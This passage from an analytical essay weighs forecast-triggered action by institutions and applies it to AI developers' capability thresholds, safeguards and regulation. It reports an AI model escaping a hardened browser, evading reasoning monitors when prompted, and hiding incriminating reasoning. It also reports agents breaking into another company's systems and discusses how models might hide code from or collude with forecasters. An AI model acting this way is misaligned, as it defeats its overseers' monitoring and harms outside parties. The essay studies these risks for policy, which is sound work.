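| Rule written in advance | A forecast that reaches the threshold | Action at the threshold, inaction below it |

The governor of the Bank of England has to explain himself whether inflation is too high or too low. Treating both errors equally suits a bank that wants to hit a target and can adjust its rate in small steps, but it would work badly for a flood agency. If the penalties for a false alarm (*f*) and a missed flood (*m*) are equal, the official waits until a flood is more likely than not, although the cost-loss rule may call for action at a probability of 10%.

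A review can take account of what people knew at the time, and it can examine false alarms as well as misses. Outside experts reviewed the WHO's response to the 2009 pandemic in this way after critics accused it of exaggerating the threat. But reviews take a long time. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry reported on the first lockdown more than five years after the lockdown began, long after Boris Johnson had left office. A minister has little to fear from a report that is years away, so reviews do more to improve an institution's procedures than to change what its current leaders do.

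The effect of criminal liability depends on a person's role. A minister with a duty to protect the public can be prosecuted for staying quiet, but hardly ever for an unnecessary alert, so she has a reason to warn even when the probability is very low. That does little harm if the message tells people to go upstairs, but it would do great harm if it told them to evacuate a city. A scientific adviser can often choose to make no public assessment, and critics warned during the L'Aquila trial that experts would do this. The acquittals should have eased this fear, but De Bernardinis's conviction still gives officials a reason never to reassure the public. That would also be a loss, because people frightened by an amateur's predictions need someone to tell them accurately how small the risk is.

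Valencia is evidence against relying on fear of prosecution. Spanish law already allowed for a severe penalty, and the alert was still late. The threat of punishment for failing to warn in time works only on officials who think a disaster is reasonably likely, and at midday Mazón was telling the public that the storm would soon weaken. Liability also gives officials a reason to argue that the decision was someone else's, as Pradas did when she pointed to the technicians.

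A rule written in advance removes most of that argument. Responsibility moves from the person who acts to the people who chose the threshold, as it does under the Red Cross's early action protocols. Those people can weigh false alarms against misses before any storm is on the way. If Valencia had linked a standard phone message to the red warning, officials would have had to justify holding it back. They would also have sent more false alarms, but the evidence on the cry-wolf effect suggests that these would have done only modest harm with a message people can follow at home.

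The drawback is that an employee who sees a danger the rule does not cover can best avoid blame by doing nothing. The people who set the threshold may also escape blame if nobody records who they were or why they chose it. A rule therefore works best when someone regularly reviews the threshold and the events that fell just below it.

### Whether officials suffer more for a miss

The two criminal cases both followed deaths, which fits the common assumption that officials suffer more for a miss than for a false alarm. A miss leaves grieving families who know when a warning could have come, whereas the harm from a false alarm is usually spread over many people. Rosa Álvarez, who leads an association of the Valencian victims' families, told the regional parliament that officials only had to do their jobs and send the alert in time, as La Voz de Galicia's *La jueza de la dana da el primer paso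 para imputar* (2026) reports. But false alarms can also end careers. David Sencer, who had urged the government to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, lost his post as director of the CDC in early 1977, although the arrival of a new administration may have contributed.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the votes of 3,141 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. They calculate separately that a 1% increase in relief spending nationwide over four years, about $122 million, would win some 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection,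 won no measurable support, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

This is only indirect evidence about warnings. Healy and Malhotra did not study false alarms, and they found no statistically significant penalty for the damage itself. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but responded far more to what those leaders did about it. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that disasters reduced mayors' chances of re-election and that voters did not reward mayors for prevention plans.

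The evidence that voters punish a miss is mixed, and none of these studies tests whether they punish a false alarm. There is stronger evidence that voters reward relief, which gives politicians a reason to wait. A governor gains no votes by spending money to act on a forecast, but can win them by sending cheques after the disaster.

However, voters may reward relief because it reaches them as cheques, not because it comes after the disaster. Healy and Malhotra found that relief won votes when it went directly to individuals but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that too. Cash paid before a flood, as in Bangladesh in 2020, might therefore be more popular than a new levee.

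*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do value prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention remained more popular than relief after respondents had considered arguments for both. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who spent more on prevention over those who spent more on relief. Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, but real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

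Both findings can be true if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas a strengthened levee may get no attention for years. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If this explanation is right, politicians who act early should publicise their work more, but they would still have to persuade voters that a disaster would otherwise have happened.

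## AI developers that acted on expected capabilities

An AI developer that pays for safeguards before measuring a dangerous ability may later have as much trouble justifying the expense as a politician who strengthens a levee. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have still done this several times since early 2025. Sometimes they acted on a forecast about unfinished models, and at other times they had a model to test but could not show that it lacked the ability.

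OpenAI and Anthropic both have if-then commitments. OpenAI's use two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and Anthropic's raise protections from AI Safety Level 2 to Level 3 (ASL-3).

| Date | Developer and ability | Why it acted | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Forecast for its next model | Could not rule it out in that model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Not ruled out in Claude Opus 4 | None in its announcement by November 2026 |
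| June 2025 | OpenAI, biology (High) | Forecast for coming models | Treated later models as High |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, cybersecurity (High) | Forecast for coming models | Treated a model as High in February 2026 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, cybersecurity (Critical) | Not ruled out in GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed on 1 September |

### Forecasts about coming models

Anthropic made the earliest of these decisions after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was well below the threshold, which is the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it had improved at tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to protect its next top model more strongly, whether or not tests had shown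 a need by then. The company wanted to start early because it expected its first safeguards to need corrections. It tested the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outsiders who found ways around them.

OpenAI published a similar forecast on 18 June 2025. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected coming models to reach its High capability level, meaning that they could help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. It gave no test scores, probability or date. The safeguards included training models to withhold step-by-step laboratory instructions, software that blocks suspicious answers, and human review of some cases. OpenAI had already applied early versions to models such as o3, which it judged to be below High. Like Anthropic, it found this early use helpful because it exposed problems in the reviewers' procedures while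 a mistake would still have done little harm. The safeguards also affected legitimate users, since OpenAI chose to give the general public less detail than a biologist might want.

In 2026 OpenAI was "treating" GPT-5.5 and a later model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High in biology, so the forecast came true in the sense that the company put models in that category. It is harder to establish whether the models could help a novice make a weapon, because nobody can run that experiment. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that its assessments depended on assumptions that are hard to test, and it planned to study novices attempting harmless laboratory tasks instead.

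For cybersecurity, OpenAI published more of its evidence. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, where the contestant breaks into a practice system, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that models could also work longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks easier. On 10 December, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". A model at that level can, for example, remotely break into well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the systems' makers.

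This was more a planning assumption than a prediction, so OpenAI could start work without first agreeing on a probability for each new model. The company was training models to refuse clear abuse, monitoring use across its products and hiring experts to attack its defences. It also planned to give vetted defenders access to abilities it would restrict for others. It released the first model it treated as High about two months later, so a developer that waited until then to start would have had two months less to prepare.

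### Abilities that developers could not rule out

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring it. The model had performed clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside specialists who tested it said it behaved unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic found that determining whether a model has crossed the threshold takes longer as models get closer to it, which is when the answer is most urgent.

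Anthropic describes its policy as requiring stronger protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Uncertainty is therefore enough to trigger the safeguards. Opus 4 would have stayed under the old ones if the policy had required proof that it had reached the threshold.

The new protections included language models that screen requests and answers, at first only for biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need longer to copy the model. The screening would block some harmless requests by mistake and needed extra computing power. Anthropic limited these drawbacks by releasing the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the old standard, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.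 By November 2026, Anthropic had not updated its announcement to say whether it was, so we can't count the decision as a hit or a false alarm.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from only a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated the model's test environments, and began monitoring its written reasoning and actions for signs of danger.

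OpenAI then spent 25 days investigating whether the alarm was justified. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

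If OpenAI had waited for that designation, its staff would have spent 25 days working on a Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one. This is the best evidence among the five decisions for acting on doubt, although OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself. It is also unclear how much of Astra's delay was due to the forecast, because OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in response to harm that had already occurred. During a cyber test, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

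The safeguards at release were stronger than before but incomplete. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it, the model refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. OpenAI also warned users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities.

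None of these announcements gave a probability. "Cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 80%, much as "unknown" could for swine flu officials in 1976. So outsiders can't tell what threshold a developer applied, or check across several models whether its uncertainty was well calibrated.

### How a small testing budget delays detection

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how late a developer would be if it waited for tests to confirm an ability. He modeled one cause of delay: the hardest test tasks are also the most expensive. He assumed that the length of task AI models can complete would double about every seven months, the trend measured in early 2025, and projected their ability to 2030. In the same data, a task that takes a person twice as long cost about twice as much to run. He set the threshold at completing half of the tasks that take a person about 12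 days.

A thorough test in the simulation ranges from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. Testers who lack the resources to run all of it drop the hardest tasks first. Bova compared two ways of reading the results. One adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. He considers this method close to usual practice. The other fits a curve of success against task length and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

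A simplified example shows why the weighted score fails. Suppose the test has tasks of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 49 days, with weights of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. A model at the threshold completes 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of them, which gives a score of 48, and the developer issues a warning at that score. Each time the model's ability doubles, its success rate at every task length rises by 20 percentage points, up to 100%.

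| Longest task kept | Share of full testing cost | Delay in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 days | 100% | None |
| 24 days | 48% | 1 month |
| 12 days | 23% | 6 months |
| 6 days | 10% | Never detected |

In the last row, even a perfect model scores only 37. Bova's simulation showed the same pattern. With the weighted score, smaller budgets delayed detection of the crossing and made it more likely that testers would never detect it. He found no such delay with the fitted curve, even under large budget cuts, because results on shorter tasks were enough to estimate performance on longer ones.

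That result probably makes the method look better than it would on real models. The simulated models' success rates followed the same kind of curve that the method fits, whereas a real model might improve suddenly on long tasks. Bova also left out tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, which he lists as a next step. His warning about missing hard tasks still applies to real tests. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench could not show how far its ability went beyond the test, so OpenAI needed new problems and experts to find out.

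### The European duty to estimate

The European Union asks AI developers to forecast their models' capabilities. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign to divide serious risks into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

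No measure in the chapter makes a safeguard depend on this estimate. Developers must describe the safeguards they would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", a condition that is observed rather than forecast. A developer that expects to reach the next tier in three months therefore has the same duties under this provision as one that expects to take three years.

Two other provisions require developers to plan ahead. Developers must leave a safety margin in case a model later improves or tests underestimate it. If they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, they must also act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards or restricting its release. This second requirement is triggered by a forecast but, like the "high risk" in WHO's pandemic rules, has no numerical threshold. The timeline estimate could serve as evidence here, since a company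 that had predicted reaching the next tier within three months could hardly claim to have been surprised.

For this to work, someone at the regulator would have to read the estimates. The experts who chaired the drafting warned in July 2025 that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit. A taskforce of signatories has since discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would make it easier to spot an estimate much less cautious than the others, much as Svensson hoped that rival forecasts would keep central banks honest.

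### Abaluck's tripwire

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecasts to decide when AI developers must pause. A government agency or its contractor would have several AI models read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. If the probability passed a set level, the developer would have to pause work on its most advanced models while people audited them. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

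Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In his example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They estimate the chance that, by June 2029, at least a million people die in an incident in which the model played a substantial part.

Because the forecast is conditional on the release, a pause followed by a quiet year would count as neither a false alarm nor a success. The forecasts that matter most, those that stop a release, would therefore go untested. Abaluck proposes scoring forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. This would expose a bad forecaster, but skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to unprecedented disasters. Even if developers went ahead every time, it would take about 300 independent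 forecasts of 1% without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that 1% was too high.

Abaluck compared scores on a public forecasting test and found that the best AI models of 2025–26 were about as good as the median member of the public in 2024, but still worse than people with a proven record. Until the models are as good as those people, he would supplement the models' forecasts with theirs. He expects the models to forecast better with access to inside information, but wants this claim tested too before anyone relies on it.

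He leaves open where to set the threshold, though he says a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He also suggests the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, which could greatly understate the total risk. With a threshold of 1%, five independent risks of 0.9% each would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.4%.

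The forecast also does not show how much of the risk a pause would remove. If the chance of a disaster is 2% with the release and still 1.5% without it because rival models offer similar help, the pause removes only half a percentage point. Abaluck accepts that such comparisons would be more useful for decisions. He settles for the simpler forecast because a regulation's effect depends heavily on its details, and a high probability at least shows that some action is needed.

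Developers would have a strong reason to hide evidence that might stop their work. Abaluck proposes audits, fines, loss of the right to train or release advanced models, and criminal penalties for concealment. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. Advanced models might also hide code from the forecasters or collude with them. Using several forecasting models from different sources, without telling developers which ones, should make collusion harder. Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent concealment entirely, so he wants the forecasters to allow for it in their probabilities. A developer with incomplete records would then receive a higher risk estimate and have to pause earlier.

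## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A developer deciding how to protect its next model has much less information than a mayor with a hurricane forecast. But the officials who ordered swine flu vaccine in 1976 also had little information, and central banks, like AI developers, have to forecast events that they influence. Some obstacles to a forecast trigger for AI therefore appeared in the seven cases, and others are new.

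### How well people have forecast AI progress

The National Hurricane Center scores hundreds of forecasts a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have published only a handful of forecasts of dangerous abilities, none with a probability. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a good track record would justify some confidence in such forecasts, but that none exists. They add that AI may become dangerous within a few generations of models, which is too few to build a track record.

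Forecasts of AI's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, are the nearest substitute because anyone can check them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questioned 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy). FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities these forecasters had assigned to four results that AI achieved by July 2025.

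| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong about all four. Similarly, one faulty link affected three seismometers in Nevada.

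But later forecasts were wrong in the same direction. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had crossed a critical threshold for biological risk early that year, which most experts had not expected until 2030. Of these forecasts, the one about biological risk is closest to the dangerous abilities in if-then commitments. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon solved 33%, the level experts had predicted for 2030. The set had only 15 problems, so the forecast was off by about three problems.

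The non-profit METR tests AI models on tasks it has also timed people doing. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes four times out of five. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert expected the longest such horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

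Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress in AI and other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected far more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred. One forecaster reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's results greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. His objection matters for biological weapons, because making one involves a lot of messy practical work. It probably matters less for hacking, where testers can try models on the same software an attacker would face.

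In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but neither individual forecasters nor the median beat a rule that extended the current trend. The trend was hard to beat partly because many of the questions, which also covered energy and weapons, concerned things that change slowly. A developer could start from the trend in its own test scores, publish a probability for each coming model and build a record as it releases them.

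Until AI forecasts have a track record, decision-makers should probably act at a lower stated probability than the cost-loss rule suggests. If events that experts call 10% likely happen 25% of the time, a decision-maker with a cost-loss ratio of 25% should act when the experts say 10%.

### The pace of change

The physics of storms doesn't change from year to year, so the Hurricane Center can base its cone on its forecast errors from the previous five years. AI models change too much in that time for the same method to work well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, on METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 33,000-fold in five years, and forecast errors from the start of the period would be little help in estimating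 the likely error at the end.

The pace of AI progress seems to be changing, which makes it harder to predict than a steady doubling would be. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that share. It also warned that its estimate rests on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

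Lead time depends heavily on where in that range the pace falls. Suppose a dangerous ability would arrive in 12 months at the old pace. It would arrive in about nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice the pace, and four months at three times. A developer that needs eight months to build its safeguards would be ready in time at 1.3 times the old pace, but not at two or three times.

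Tests also become less useful as models improve, as OpenAI found when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful in AI research are getting harder to measure. METR has had to add tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set.

Developers hope to get warning of a dangerous ability from precursor abilities, which are simpler skills that should appear first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways they could get no warning. Both abilities may appear between one test and the next, or a single improvement in training may produce them at the same time.

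Central banks and health authorities also work with relationships that change over time, but they still use forecasts and revise them as conditions change. A developer could likewise update its forecast with every new model. For safeguards that take a long time to build, it should plan around the early end of the forecast's range of dates, because planning around the average date would often mean starting too late.

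### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Two teams testing the same AI model may disagree about what it can do, whereas two meteorologists with working instruments will roughly agree on the wind speed. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in one security test. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A test can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A forecast that a model will stay below a threshold might come true only because the testers did not try very hard.

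The threshold may also be open to interpretation. One of Anthropic's thresholds refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. TheZvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had read METR's report and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already. In recent documents, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and then at 1.7. People could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the acceleration is dramatic. METR (2025) had already noted significant disagreement about how to interpret such measurements, and it ran a pilot study with FRI to find out where experts differed most.

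Other institutions use conditions that are just as vague, such as "high risk" in WHO's rules. The Fed's wait for maximum employment in 2021 shows how such a condition can delay action.

Austin avoided this problem by basing its thresholds on hospital admissions. An AI developer could similarly forecast a model's score on a particular test by a stated date, with stated tools and effort. Experts would decide in advance which safeguard each score requires. They could still choose the wrong test, but outsiders could see their assumptions.

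Barnett and Thiergart go further. They want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, outside experts to review them, and development to halt if the justification is inadequate. Publication would be useful under any kind of trigger. But they also argue that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, and if they are right, the rule would stop development almost immediately.

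### Forecasting one's own next model

Like a central bank, and unlike a mayor facing a hurricane, an AI developer can change what it forecasts. It decides how much computing power to use, what to train a model to do and whether to release it, so a forecast can lead it to act in a way that makes the forecast wrong. If it forecasts a 60% chance of a dangerous ability within a year and then cancels the training run, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Some central banks publish the interest rates they expect to set. A developer could similarly state the training plan that its forecast assumes, at least to a regulator if the plan is secret.

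Forecasts that lead a developer to pause training mostly go untested, and Abaluck's tripwire shares this weakness. A developer that strengthens its safeguards instead still trains the model, so it can test whether the predicted ability arrives and build a record of how accurate its forecasts are.

Control over the hazard also has an advantage, because a developer can respond by degrees, as a central bank does when it raises its rate by a quarter of a point. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a policy of this kind. In its model, nobody knows at first whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. A company learns more by scaling it up, which it cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. The company gains more from success, or suffers less from harm, than society does. A regulator limits how far the company may scale the technology in each period and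 changes the limit as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns and however much it likes risk. A company that likes risk will go slower than the limit only if caution is also good for everyone else, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to go faster. They also show that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon later. The Fed's promise of September 2020, by contrast, became harder to defend as inflation rose.

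A speed limit would spare developers and regulators an all-or-nothing decision like the one on swine flu vaccine in March 1976. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it.

### Developers that judge themselves

An AI developer usually makes the forecast, decides how to respond and bears the cost of any delay, so it has a reason to conclude that the danger is remote. The Hurricane Center loses nothing when a city evacuates. A central bank both forecasts and decides, as an AI developer does, but it doesn't lose sales when it raises interest rates.

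Developers sometimes make bolder forecasts than most experts do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of their experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But a general warning does a company little harm and may even impress investors, whereas a forecast that requires the company to pause could stop a product launch. A company that makes bold public predictions may therefore not be as bold when a forecast has consequences for it.

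Outside forecasters would have less to gain or lose, but they also know less. TheZvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR reached its higher estimate with the help of results from unreleased models. Independent forecasters therefore need inside access, but a developer can still limit what they can publish. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

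Asking the staff can produce unreliable estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Abaluck suggests that companies could give employees money to bet on internal prediction markets, which would at least reward careful answers.

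His proposal for AI forecasters has become more practical since he published it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are now probably about as accurate as superforecasters on a general test. Nobody has yet shown that these systems forecast dangerous abilities equally well.

### Competitors

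If Anthropic pauses, OpenAI may release a similar model and win its customers, and the public may face the same danger anyway. Hurricane evacuations don't have this problem, since evacuating Mobile does not bring the storm to New Orleans any sooner. Governments did compete for vaccine in 2009, but that competition rewarded those that acted early.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the two are level and one pauses alone, the danger does not fall, because the other keeps advancing. A company in the lead can reduce the danger by pausing, but only until its rival catches up.

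Take the simplest version, in which the annual risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. Two companies that start level with safety earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing if

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development, and α − β is the rate at which each company's profit grows when both race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits grow by 10% a year, both companies do better by racing until the risk exceeds 5% a year. When the risk is low, the companies can be expected to race. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels restraint can last but mutual racing cannot.

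The companies in the model care only about their own profits. Everyone else would lose much more in a disaster, so both companies could keep racing at a risk of 3% a year, even if the public found that risk intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies took some of the public's loss into account.

At intermediate levels of risk, a company might slow down if it expected its rival to do the same. But it would need to know what the rival was doing, and developers often keep their best models secret until release. Fudenberg and Koh find that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A trigger for pauses would therefore work better if it applied to all leading developers and an inspector could see their unreleased models. A national regulator could arrange this only in its own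 country. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does not solve this problem, because their model has only one company.

Competition is a weaker objection to a trigger that starts safeguards than to one that delays a release. Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 and still released the model. Safeguards that annoy customers or slow the model down can reduce sales, but by much less than staying out of the market for six months would.

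### Losses that nobody can price

The cost-loss rule requires both a probability and a loss. For the worst outcomes of AI, people disagree enormously about the probability and may refuse to put a figure on the loss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

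Suppose a pause costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of that risk. By the concerned group's estimate, it reduces the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than $5 trillion. By the sceptics' estimate, it reduces the chance by only 0.012 points, so the catastrophe would have to cost more than about $830 trillion.

Many people would value humanity's survival above either sum, and under the rule both groups should then pause. But with a loss that large, the rule also justifies almost anything else that might slightly reduce the risk. Someone who believes that a pause would give the lead to a more reckless rival can use the same enormous loss to argue against pausing. The American health secretary's case for mass vaccination in 1976 had the same weakness.

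The rule still works for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week. For the largest ones, a decision-maker can compare how much risk each measure removes per dollar without putting a value on the loss. If better security costs $1 billion and removes as much risk as the $100 billion pause, the security should come first.

Another option is to set a maximum acceptable risk and look for the least burdensome way to stay below it, as Austin's modellers did for hospital beds. Someone still has to estimate each plan's risk, and the concerned group and the sceptics would rarely agree on whether it was below the limit. FRI hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but in its 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost completely unrelated to their long-term views.

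### What a quiet year proves

A developer can test whether a model has gained a predicted ability, but not whether someone would have used that ability to cause a disaster. A year without an AI-assisted epidemic could mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried, or that the model would have been no help.

The same uncertainty affects judgements of past warnings. In 2023 prominent people signed an open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments". Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the call premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Their second reason is stronger, since some dangers and benefits only become visible at larger scale. The absence of harm is weaker evidence, because even if the risk of a disaster had been 1% a year, there would have been about a 97% chance of three years without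 one.

Comparing those who acted on a forecast with those who did not can help, and competition between AI developers may make such comparisons possible. If one company releases a model with strict filters and another releases an equally capable one without them, investigators can see which model criminals use. This could work for fraud and hacking, which are common enough to count, but hardly for engineered epidemics. A developer can also record the dangerous requests its filters block, though many would never have led to an attack.

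Whether the ability appeared is therefore a fairer test of a capability forecast than whether harm followed. Because a lack of disasters will not show whether the forecast was right, a developer that acts on one should also write down at the start what evidence would change its mind. The swine flu officials failed to do this.

### The seven cases and AI compared

A "yes" in the table means that the condition makes a forecast trigger easier to use. The ratings are rough, and those for AI refer to dangerous abilities, not ordinary benchmark scores. Influenza and COVID-19 have the most in common with AI. Competition is the only difficulty AI faces that none of the seven cases shares even partly.

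| Condition | Bank of England | Federal Reserve | Hurricanes | Earthquakes | Disaster aid | Influenza | COVID-19 | AI |
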